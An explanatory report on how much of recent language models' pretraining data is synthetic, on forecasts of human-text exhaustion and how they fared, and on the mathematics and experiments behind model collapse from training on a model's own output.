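The table has no row for Moonshot's Kimi models. Yandex cites the Kimi K2 technical report as related work on presenting the same knowledge in varied forms instead of repeating identical text. The citation places Kimi K2 among the models trained on rephrased data, but gives no amount for it or its successors. The K2 team, whose models are unrelated to Kimi K2, used one of those successors, Kimi K3, as a teacher to generate fine-tuning data.

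### Categories that hide the synthetic part

NVIDIA sorts crawled pages by quality and keeps rephrased versions in separate groups, as it also did in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For Ultra, web pages, both human-written and rephrased, supplied about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and about 38% in the remaining quarter of training, or about 46% overall. Rephrased pages alone must therefore make up less than that. These figures exclude synthetic instruction-style data.

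The software company JetBrains uses an even broader category. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) puts 70% of the first training phase under "web and general knowledge", which includes rewritten Wikipedia pages, model-written encyclopedia articles and large synthetic corpora derived from web crawls. A reader who took "web" to mean human writing would badly underestimate the synthetic share.

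Even a precise percentage may be a planned sampling rate, which can differ from the share of tokens actually used. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports setting its training program to draw 10% of a 100-billion-token run from text in Indian languages, both synthetic and natural.

Yandex rewrote only about a tenth of the mathematical web pages in its corpus, but used 19 formats, including lecture notes, debates and school problems, which produced 115 billion tokens. For programming, it added 200 billion tokens of rewrites to 245 billion tokens of original pages. It rewrote about 30% of the web documents it had selected for factual knowledge, and gives cost as the reason it didn't rewrite more.

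### What the K2-Horizon figures cover

Four of the six K2-Horizon models, with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters, trained on the 22-trillion-token corpus. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its training began before all the data was ready, so the K2 team chose a second-phase mix to make its overall proportions match those of the other models. Those proportions imply that about 7 trillion of its tokens were synthetic. The smallest model trained on only 5.03 trillion tokens in total.

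Nearly 17% of the 22-trillion-token corpus is worked solutions to problems. The team collected about 250 million mathematics problems, over 80% of which came from programs that fill in templates. Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved them. GPT-OSS then rewrote Qwen3's solutions as study guides and as dialogues, such as debates and interviews. The two sets of solutions and two sets of rewrites total about 3.3 trillion tokens, or some 13,000 for each original problem.

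Some additions fall outside the definition of synthetic data because no language model wrote them, although no human did either. The team appended questions to good web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs, and used an ordinary program to compute the answers.

The team chose a "web-heavy" mix over candidates with much more synthetic text. Four categories consist almost entirely of model-written text: code reasoning, math reasoning, instruction data and texts that demonstrate behaviours such as planning. Together they made up 45% of the web-heavy mix, 59% of a "math-heavy" one and 62% of an "SFT-heavy" one, named after supervised fine-tuning, the source of its instruction-style data.

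In test runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the SFT-heavy mix averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks and the web-heavy mix 36.6. The team then fitted formulas to small runs and predicted that the order would reverse for a 31-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, with the web-heavy mix scoring 57.4 and the SFT-heavy mix 55.1. The team suggests that mathematics and instruction data help small models quickly but soon stop adding much, while larger models can use the breadth of the web.

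This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, but it is a prediction for a model about 20 times larger than the biggest one in the fit, trained on about 340 times as many tokens. The K2 team trained its large models only on mixes derived from the web-heavy one, so it cannot compare them with large models trained on the alternatives.

### Diversity before correctness

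The K2 team treats diversity as the main constraint on synthetic data because a generator writing trillions of tokens falls back on a few patterns. GPT-OSS ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!", a phrase the team removed. A less visible pattern remained in one set of mid-training examples, where an agent always found its code in a folder called /workspace. The trained model kept looking there even when the code was elsewhere. On tests that did not name the folder, it needed twice as many commands, and its pass rate fell by 40%.

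The team's first remedy is to vary the prompt. Each programming task starts from one of 1,304 reference algorithms and a snippet of real code. The prompt also has randomly chosen settings, which the team calls "diversity knobs", for features such as difficulty, field of application and how vaguely to state the request. The settings allow 50.3 million combinations, or about 66 billion when multiplied by the number of algorithms. GPT-OSS wrote 259 million usable tasks from these prompts. Even tasks about the same algorithm shared, on average, only 1% of their five-word sequences.

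The second remedy is to give the generator source documents. The team built a search engine over 994 million web documents and retrieved eight for each of about 6 million questions. GPT-OSS then used the documents to write text in a prescribed form, such as a legal memorandum, a plan with a fixed budget or a counterfactual argument. This produced 3.18 trillion tokens.

The team measured how repetitive the synthetic text was by compressing it. Compression programs store repeated passages only once, so repetitive text shrinks more. The final version compressed about as much as human web pages and code, while an earlier version made without search or adjustable settings was clearly more repetitive.

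Compression detects repeated wording, but it would miss an opinion or factual error that recurs in different words. Varying the prompts also doesn't remove the generator's own tendencies. GPT-OSS wrote most of the synthetic text in K2-Horizon, so its tendencies in what to include and emphasize probably affect much of the corpus, despite the billions of possible prompts.

Yandex had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its synthetic answers to questions about people's ages always added dates, as in "Andrei Tarkovsky was 54 (born April 4, 1932; died December 29, 1986)". After training on them, the model sometimes confused ages with dates. If the prompt began with an example that gave Pushkin's year of birth, the model answered questions about the ages of other dead writers with their years of birth. Yandex then rewrote the training questions and answers in varied styles and settings, which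 removed the effect in the cases it tested.

Diversity is also one of the K2 team's reasons for keeping solutions that contain mistakes. The team does not check most answers or run most generated code. It treats each token in a document as a small training example. If a solution contains "2 + 2 = 5", the 5 is a bad example, but the tokens around it can still be good ones. A solution that ends in the wrong answer may contain thousands of tokens of valid notation and method, all of which a strict filter would discard.

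The team does remove defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops and texts that break off. It also checks answers where checking is easy. For prompts that require a certain number of paragraphs or forbid a word, a program tests the responses, and the team keeps only those that meet every requirement.

The argument works best for random errors, which correct examples elsewhere in the corpus can outweigh. It is weaker when the generator makes the same mistake every time, because the student then trains on a consistent error. An early error can also lead to mistakes in the reasoning that follows, so the damage may extend well beyond one token.

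### One corpus, many models

NVIDIA publishes much of its pretraining data, and other companies train on it. Motif used every part of the Nemotron pretraining collection that NVIDIA had released, after filtering some of it. This data makes up about 70% of Motif 3's corpus, or nearly 9 trillion tokens. Much of it is human writing that NVIDIA collected, including web pages and source code, so the 70% is not the synthetic share of the corpus.

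The synthetic proportion depends on which parts of the collection a developer keeps. The K2 team took only the better-quality parts of Nemotron-CC, the collection's web portion, and about three quarters of those tokens were rephrased pages, translations or generated questions and answers. The Steerling-8B team compared human text, synthetic text and a mixture from Nemotron-CC in training runs of 10 billion tokens each (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). The average scores were almost identical, at 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9% respectively, and the team used the human text because it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

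SK Telecom also used NVIDIA's data. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, Nemotron-CC was the largest source in the company's pool of 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text. The first and longest stage of training drew 3.68 trillion tokens from that pool. SK Telecom took code from a Nemotron dataset as well.

A shared corpus also contains text from models that neither NVIDIA nor the lab using the corpus built. The K2 team removed the outputs of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B from one Nemotron instruction dataset and those of Meta's Llama from others. Motif lists the dataset with the Qwen outputs among its sources. Unless Motif removed them too, Motif 3 was trained partly on Qwen's text, whether or not Motif ever ran Qwen itself.

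Models from unrelated companies can therefore be trained on text from the same generators. If a generator's text contained a recurring quirk or false claim, several models trained on it could reproduce it, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The K2 team has now released its synthetic data too, so the text that GPT-OSS and Qwen3 generated for it can spread in the same way.

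### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI

No comparable mix is available for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, so any percentage for them is a guess. The European and Californian disclosure rules do not require a percentage.

The text that some of these companies' models generate for other developers is better documented. OpenAI's GPT-OSS generated trillions of tokens for K2-Horizon, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the examples from which Pleias built its SYNTH pipeline. Neither case shows what OpenAI or Google trains its own models on.

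All four companies probably use some synthetic pretraining data, since rephrasing text improves results for a modest amount of compute, and they have plenty of it. The share is much harder to infer, because they may hold licensed or private human text that open developers lack, which would reduce their need for synthetic data.

### Has any large model passed one half?

By the developers' own counts, synthetic data makes up less than half of the pretraining data for every large model in the table. K2-Horizon comes closest to half, at about 45%. SYNTH's models are trained entirely on synthetic data, but they are small and their data comes from a narrow set of sources.

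More than half of K2-Horizon's pretraining data is probably synthetic, if the count includes synthetic text that the K2 team took from others. The four mostly synthetic categories account for about 10 trillion tokens, so the team's figure seems to leave out the rephrased pages in its "web" category. That category makes up about a third of the mix, and if even a sixth of it were synthetic, the synthetic share of the whole mix would exceed half.

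The real proportion is likely much higher. The K2 team had about 1.9 trillion tokens of its own good web pages. It also had 5.6 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC, about three quarters of them synthetic. If it sampled these sources in proportion to their size, more than half of the web category and around 60% of the whole corpus were synthetic. The team does not make this calculation, and different sampling rates would change the result.

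Motif 3's corpus could also be about half synthetic. If three quarters of its Nemotron data were synthetic, as in the K2 team's selection, that synthetic portion alone would make up about 52% of the corpus. But Motif used a different selection, with a good deal of human-written code, so this is much weaker evidence than the estimate for K2-Horizon. Machine-written pages in ordinary web crawls would raise all these figures by an unknown amount.

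If we count only information that no human wrote, the synthetic share of each model's training data is probably far below half. Most of Trinity Large's synthetic text restates web pages, and much of K2-Horizon's restates retrieved documents or works through the same problems several times. New information is most likely to come from the worked solutions that make up 17% of K2-Horizon's corpus, but many of those solve routine exercises, such as deciding whether a large number is prime.

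## What has been forecast about the share of synthetic data, and how have the forecasts fared?

The best-known forecasts predict when developers will run out of human text, not how much synthetic text they will use. The research company Gartner predicted a share for synthetic data but did not define what it was counting. Most predictions by the heads of AI companies are too vague to score.

### When will human text run out?

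Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), writing for the research group Epoch AI, predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 version, under the same title, moved the date to 2028 and estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

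Their estimate starts with the size of Google's index, as a stand-in for the public web:

S = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(years since 2024)

N is the number of web pages (about 250 billion), B the bytes of plain text per page (about 7,000), T the tokens per byte (about a quarter) and g the yearly growth (0% to 10%). Multiplying the central values of N, B and T gives about 440 trillion tokens. The inputs are very uncertain, especially the number of pages. A simulation that combines their ranges gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

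To turn this raw stock into the effective stock, Villalobos and colleagues first assume that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. They then multiply the result by up to five, because training on the same text several times gives some of the benefit of training on new text. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repetition, and the amount of distinct, usable text is closer to 100 trillion.

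They project demand in two ways. The first extends the past trend, in which the largest training sets grew about 2.4 times a year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, this gives about 330 trillion in 2028. The second starts from compute. A model makes the best use of its training compute at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model trained on D tokens should have D/20 parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the compute C is 6 × (D/20) × D, which gives:

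D = √(20C / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the whole effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues give the two projections equal weight and expect a model to use the full stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

The date also depends on overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than the 20-to-1 ratio recommends. Developers do this because smaller models cost less to run. Overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the data needed for a given amount of compute by √k. If developers overtrain by a factor of 5, they need 2.2 times as much data and use the full stock by 2027. If they overtrain by a factor of 100, they need ten times as much and use it by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 10.

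### Why the date moved, and how it looks now

The first version of the forecast assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by a further two to five times. Together, these changes bring the original estimate to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens, most of the way to the new estimate.

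Fortune (2024) gives the first forecast's cutoff as 2026, while Epoch AI's own page gives 2024. With either date, the revision shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about data quality and repetition.

The 2025 date for extreme overtraining has also passed, and no developer has disclosed a training run close to 300 trillion tokens. The largest run on a chart that Tramel presented in February 2026 used about 40 trillion. The historical trend would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026, so disclosed training sets are growing more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues projected. But the leading companies do not publish their totals and may be closer to the trend.

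Extrapolating from training compute gives a date closer to the original forecast. In a mid-2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundredth of the compute at which a model would use the full stock. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would close the gap a little under three years after Grok 4's release, around the middle of 2028. Any compute used for reinforcement learning would make the date later, because reinforcement learning doesn't use up web text.

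Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the forecast since 2024. Its page still showed the old figures at the end of May 2026, and a commentary by Data Stewards on the AI Index, an annual review of the field, repeats the range of 2026 to 2032.

None of this is a forecast of the synthetic share. Villalobos and colleagues leave AI-generated text out of their estimate of the text stock and discuss it as one of several ways to keep scaling after human text runs short. They expect at least some of those ways to succeed, so they do not predict that progress will stop in 2028.

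The synthetic share can also rise long before any shortage. Arcee and the K2 team used 40% to 45% synthetic text in training mixes of 20 trillion to 22 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the estimated stock. They generated text for reasons other than running out of web text, so the date when web text runs out is a poor guide to the synthetic share.

### Gartner's 60%

Gartner made two predictions about synthetic data in the summer of 2021. Andrews, in *What Is Synthetic Data?*, an introduction published by NVIDIA, traces one to a 24 June report by Gartner analysts Leinar Ramos and Jitendra Subramanyam, who predicted that by 2030 most of the data used in AI would be artificial. They counted data generated by rules, statistical models, simulations and other techniques.

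In the other prediction, Gartner expected 60% of "the data used for the development of AI and analytics projects" to be synthetic by 2024, according to INFORMS (2022), a society for operations research. The prediction seems to have first appeared publicly in a post by Andrew White on Gartner's blog on 24 July 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Are You Still Using Real Data to Train Your AI?* (2022) links to the post.

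The 60% claim broadened as people repeated it. A month after INFORMS, Tech Brew (2022) applied it to "all AI training data". Gartner (2023) applied it to "data for AI" and gave a starting point of 1% in 2021. The wording of the 2030 prediction also varied. Gartner's *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022) predicted that synthetic data would "completely overshadow real data in AI models". Three months later, AI Business reported a softer prediction, that it would do so in "a wide range of AI models".

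Neither prediction was about pretraining language models. Gartner made both more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and its examples included cashierless shops and banks that simulate financial markets. Tech Brew's examples were tables of purchases, artificial faces and simulated road scenes for self-driving cars.

Companies wanted such data because real records were private or expensive to label. Andrews cites an estimate that an image costing $6 to label could be generated, with its label, for six cents. Aetion's *Predictions and resolutions for synthetic data* (2021) lists the 60% figure with other Gartner predictions, including one that synthetic data would help companies avoid 70% of penalties for privacy violations by 2025.

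The 60% prediction cannot be scored, because Gartner gave no unit for it or for the 1% starting point. A driving simulator can produce so much video that synthetic data could pass 60% of all bytes while most AI projects used none. Counting records, projects or spending would give other answers.

The prediction would have failed if applied to language-model pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, was among the best-known models to rely heavily on synthetic text, and Tramel puts its synthetic share at about 40%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, from the same year, contained 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens out of 6.3 trillion, or 30%.

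Gartner's prediction for 2030 is still unresolved. If "overshadow" means more than half of pretraining tokens, the largest open models are already close to that share. "Completely overshadow" suggests a much higher share, though Gartner did not specify one.

Gartner's more recent predictions concern the risks of synthetic data. Gartner (2025) expects 60% of data and analytics leaders to face "critical failures" in managing synthetic data by 2027. Gartner (2026) expects future language models to train increasingly on the output of earlier ones and warns of model collapse, but it does not forecast what share of training data will be synthetic.

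### Predictions by the heads of AI companies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closest to predicting a share. At an event in May 2023, he said he was "pretty confident that soon all data will be synthetic data", a remark that Futurism describes as a quip. Taken literally, his prediction has not come true for pretraining, since large open models still train on a lot of human text. But he gave no date, and he may not have meant "all" seriously.

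Sam Altman's other remarks were more careful. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, quotes him telling a 2023 investment conference that developers should be all right once they pass the "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which a model is good enough to write good training data. Later, at the AI for Good Global Summit, he argued that the quality of data matters more than whether a human wrote it. The Decoder reports that he also said OpenAI had enough data for its next model.

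In a 2023 interview that Villalobos and colleagues cite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI systems. No such halt has occurred, which fits his estimate but would fit an estimate of 1% or 40% almost as well.

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made a stronger claim at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024, saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet. He added that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He named synthetic data as part of what would come next, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, but did not predict how much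 of it developers would use.

Less than a year later, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, reported a very large improvement between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, writing "No walls in sight!" This is evidence against the idea that pretraining had already stopped improving models, but weaker evidence against Sutskever's prediction that pretraining in its existing form would end. Google has not published Gemini 3's pretraining mix, so the improvement could have come from more human text, more synthetic text or better methods.

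Elon Musk, who runs xAI, went further in January 2025. He said in an interview streamed on X that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened "basically last year". The available estimates contradict him if he meant public text. The largest disclosed training sets contain about 40 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, while the web probably holds around 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text. Private messages and company records would add much more.

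Musk's claim would be closer to the truth if he meant only the good text that is easiest to collect. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the basis of most open training sets. Tramel estimates that filtering it leaves about 15 trillion tokens, and many developers already train on that much text in total.

### How fast would the share rise if human text stayed fixed?

Suppose developers have H tokens of human text, use all of it once and fill the rest of a training run of D tokens with synthetic text. The synthetic share is then:

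share = 1 − H / D

Trinity Large and K2-Horizon each had about 12 trillion non-synthetic tokens, by their developers' counts. If that amount stays fixed, the synthetic share reaches one half when the total reaches 24 trillion tokens and 73% when it reaches 44 trillion. The share then rises more slowly, reaching 90% at 120 trillion tokens, and it would never reach 100% unless developers discarded the human text.

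The pace depends on how quickly training sets grow. At the historical rate of 2.4 times a year, a 22-trillion-token training set would double to 44 trillion in about ten months. Open developers have not kept up that rate recently. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the trend would imply about 86 trillion in 2026, but most large open models of 2026 used between 12 trillion and 30 trillion.

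H is even less certain. Some of the 12 trillion tokens are machine-written, so the amount of human text is lower. But Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion raw tokens, of which 10% to 40% are usable, or 13 trillion to 52 trillion. Twelve trillion is thus close to what strict filtering of Common Crawl would leave, and a more lenient filter would leave several times as much.

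If a developer trains on the human text r times, the share of synthetic data needed becomes 1 − rH/D, or zero if rH is larger than D.

| Human text | Passes | Share needed at 24 trillion tokens | At 44 trillion | At 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion | 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 12 trillion | 2 | 0% | 45% | 76% |
| 12 trillion | 4 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| 52 trillion | 1 | 0% | 0% | 48% |

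For a training run of 44 trillion tokens, the share of synthetic text needed ranges from zero to nearly three quarters, depending only on assumptions about filtering and repetition. The formula calculates how much a developer would need to fill the run, which may be quite different from how much the developer chooses to use.

### Could developers repeat human text or find more of it?

Training on the same text four times would remove the need for synthetic data in many of these cases, but four passes may be too many for current models. Nearly all leading models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. Each expert sees only a fraction of the training data, and Tramel warns that such models memorise repeated text sooner. He puts the practical limit at about two passes, compared with about four for conventional models.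 His estimate is less certain because it is based on practitioners' experience, whereas the figure of four comes from published experiments.

Developers can also rewrite a text instead of repeating it. Moonshot found that training once on each of ten rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on a single rewrite. Using many rewrites raises the synthetic share above what the shortage of human-written text alone would require.

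Licensed text would add little. Tramel estimates that social media and forums like Reddit could supply one or two trillion tokens, and news, book and academic publishers at most one trillion. Adding the upper estimates to the 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl gives about 18 trillion, which would raise the size at which a training set becomes half synthetic from 30 trillion tokens to 36 trillion.

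Private text is far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. No single developer could use it all, since competing companies own different parts of it. Much of it is also low quality, and training on private messages would violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits.

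Rogelberg cites a 2024 study of 14,000 web domains by the MIT-led Data Provenance Initiative, which found that site owners were increasingly restricting crawlers, with restrictions reaching 45% for some datasets. Law-abiding developers could therefore have less human text to collect even as the web grows.

Paying people to write training text would cost too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating about half that many words a year in 2024.

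Images and video are another source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, which puts the web's images at about 300 trillion tokens and its video at about 1,350 trillion. They conclude that this is too little to prevent a shortage for long. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or chemistry from a typical second of video. Scientific instruments, such as those used in genomics, produce much more data, but researchers have not shown that it improves language models in general.

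### Could models learn more from less?

A developer with a fixed amount of text can still train a larger model on it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before it stopped helping. But the resulting models would be expensive to run, and developers overtrain in order to get models that are cheaper to run.

Better training methods could also reduce the need for data. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with wide uncertainty. Some of that improvement comes from using data more efficiently, but nobody has measured how much. If data efficiency improved as quickly as training sets grew, developers could keep improving models with the same human text, and the synthetic share would not have to rise.

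Reinforcement learning also reduces the pressure, because it requires tasks and a way to check answers but no new web pages. Developers greatly expanded its use in 2025, and compute spent on it does not enlarge the pretraining set. But the model learns from text it wrote itself, so the synthetic share across all stages of training would rise even if the pretraining mix stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning may also make synthetic pretraining data more valuable. Tramel describes an experiment by Akter and colleagues, who pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, 20% of which were reasoning data. After pretraining, the model scored 50% on coding tests, compared with 41% for a model trained without the reasoning data. The gap was larger after reinforcement learning, when the two models scored 32% and 13% on a harder coding test. If this holds for larger models, companies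 that invest in reinforcement learning will have a reason to add more worked reasoning to their pretraining data, and models write most of that kind of text.

### Need, cost and choice

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Experiments have since shown gains from rephrasing ordinary web text, so developers have a reason to use synthetic data even when they have plenty of human text.

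Cost is unlikely to stop them. Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator produces a billion tokens for $14 to $35 on 2024 hardware and for $0.75 to $3.70 on 2026 hardware. Ten trillion tokens would then cost at most $350,000 on the older chips and $37,000 on the newer ones. These are rough estimates for simple rewriting, made by an employee of the company that sells the chips. Long worked solutions from a large model cost much more.

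Lack of variety limits the synthetic share more than cost does. Tramel jokes about running 5 trillion tokens through a prompt 100 times for less than $100,000, then points out that more text in the same format soon stops helping. A developer who wants a synthetic share of 80% or 90% therefore has to find many useful ways to transform the same sources, or have models produce material that isn't in them.

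Synthetic data will probably make up most of the training tokens for large open models within the next few years, and it probably already does for K2-Horizon. A share above 90% looks much less likely, because developers would have to train on more than 120 trillion tokens or discard human text that still improves their models.

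## Why does a model trained on its own output degrade?

A model learns language from a finite sample of text, so its estimates of how common things are will be slightly wrong, and it may miss rare things altogether. If the next model trains only on the first one's output, it inherits these errors, has no original text to correct them with, and adds errors of its own. The errors build up as this is repeated.

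### Copying a bell curve

Suppose a "model" is only a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out the curve is. Each generation works as follows:

1. Draw n random numbers from the current curve.
2. Fit a new curve to those numbers by estimating their mean and variance.
3. Discard the numbers and the old curve, and start again from the new one.

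The usual way to fit the curve, maximum likelihood, picks the one under which the sample is most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, m:

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

This comes out slightly too small on average. The sample mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the numbers are closer to it than to the true mean. An identity gives the size of the gap:

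Σ (xᵢ − m)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals nσ². The second equals σ², because the mean of n numbers has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ², so the expected value of s² is (1 − 1/n)σ². After t generations:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance, and about 37% remains after 100 generations.

Meanwhile, the mean drifts, because each generation centres its curve on a slightly different sample. If many people ran the process separately, their curves would narrow and move apart until each was a spike in a different place. The variance between their means would exactly equal the average variance the curves had lost.

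Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the curve still collapses, because its variance goes to zero with probability 1.

Both statements are true because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original, so a typical chain shrinks while a few very wide ones keep the average up. With n = 100, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the corrected estimate and about 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse within a single chain, since developers can't afford to train many chains and average them.

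*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time this collapse takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. With a million numbers per generation, 100 generations would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance.

### How rare items vanish

Language consists of separate items such as words, names and facts, many of them rare. Suppose a model learns how often each item occurs in a dataset of n items and then generates a new dataset of the same size. An item with probability 1/n should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is:

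(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

If an item is missing from the training sample, a model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can produce it. An item that survives the first generation faces the same risk in the next one.

Suresh and colleagues work out how long an item lasts. If it occurs c times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is approximately:

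1 − exp(−c × g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k + 1) = 1 − exp(−g(k))

| Occurrences in the original data | Chance of surviving 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The formula depends on the number of copies of the item, not the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset protects an item only if it contains more copies of it. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and a great many are rare, so even an enormous dataset contains many items that occur only once or twice. Collecting more data makes some items common enough to be safe, but others will still be rare enough to be lost.

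If the process continues long enough, only one item is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so a word that makes up 5% of the text has a 5% chance. Biologists have studied the same process for a century as genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare gene variants by chance. Gilestro (2026) points out in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that the probability that two randomly chosen items differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. The expected variance of the bell curve shrinks by the same factor.

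In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for when repeated resampling first eliminates an item. In simulations with 100 items and a million samples per generation, the first item disappeared after 46 generations on average, as the formula predicted. They then retrained a small neural network on its own predictions, using sequences with 30 possible states and 100,000 samples per generation. The first state disappeared after about 311 generations on average, and the spread of times over 100 runs again matched the formula. Sampling noise alone could therefore explain the losses in this network, though the network was far simpler than a language model.

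Real networks reproduce the frequencies in their training data only approximately. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in principle come back. Gilestro found that networks generating sequences gave some probability to items missing from their training data, and lost variety more slowly than pure sampling would predict. An image model instead concentrated on its most common outputs, and went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Spreading probability to missing items doesn't recover lost knowledge, because the network fills the gaps according to its own prior.

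### Three sources of error, two stages of collapse

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error:

- **Finite sampling** (statistical approximation error) is the loss described above. They consider it the main source, and it would disappear with infinite data.
- **Limited expressivity** (functional expressivity error) means that the model cannot represent the true distribution. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks will put a lot of probability in the valley between them, however much data there is.
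- **Imperfect training** (functional approximation error) comes from the training procedure, for example from a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the weights, or from the choice of loss.

If limited expressivity is the only source of error, it causes damage only once. After a single bell curve has replaced the two peaks, the next model can copy that curve perfectly. The errors can also interact, because a more flexible model may represent the true distribution better but may also reproduce the chance features of its training sample more closely.

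They divide collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, its rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. In the calculations above, early collapse starts in the first generation, while late collapse takes on the order of n generations. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, sampling noise alone would therefore take far too long to produce late collapse, but it could begin to remove rare items immediately.

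Early collapse is easy to miss because common content dominates most average scores. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups. Xie and Hu suggest watching for a rising probability of the most frequent tokens, fewer distinct word sequences and falling performance on rare subjects.

### The language-model experiment

To test this on text, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the collection, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process up to generation 9. They ran each experiment five times.

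Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity on the original test text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

In one version of the experiment, each generation trained for five epochs and kept none of the original text. Shumailov and colleagues describe the lost performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, rather than from 20 to 28, because the starting score was 34. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

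In the other version, each generation trained for ten epochs on data that included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

Given a passage on medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with somewhat confused sentences about architecture, generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to test whether repetition was causing the collapse, but the penalty made later models worse and doubled the perplexity.

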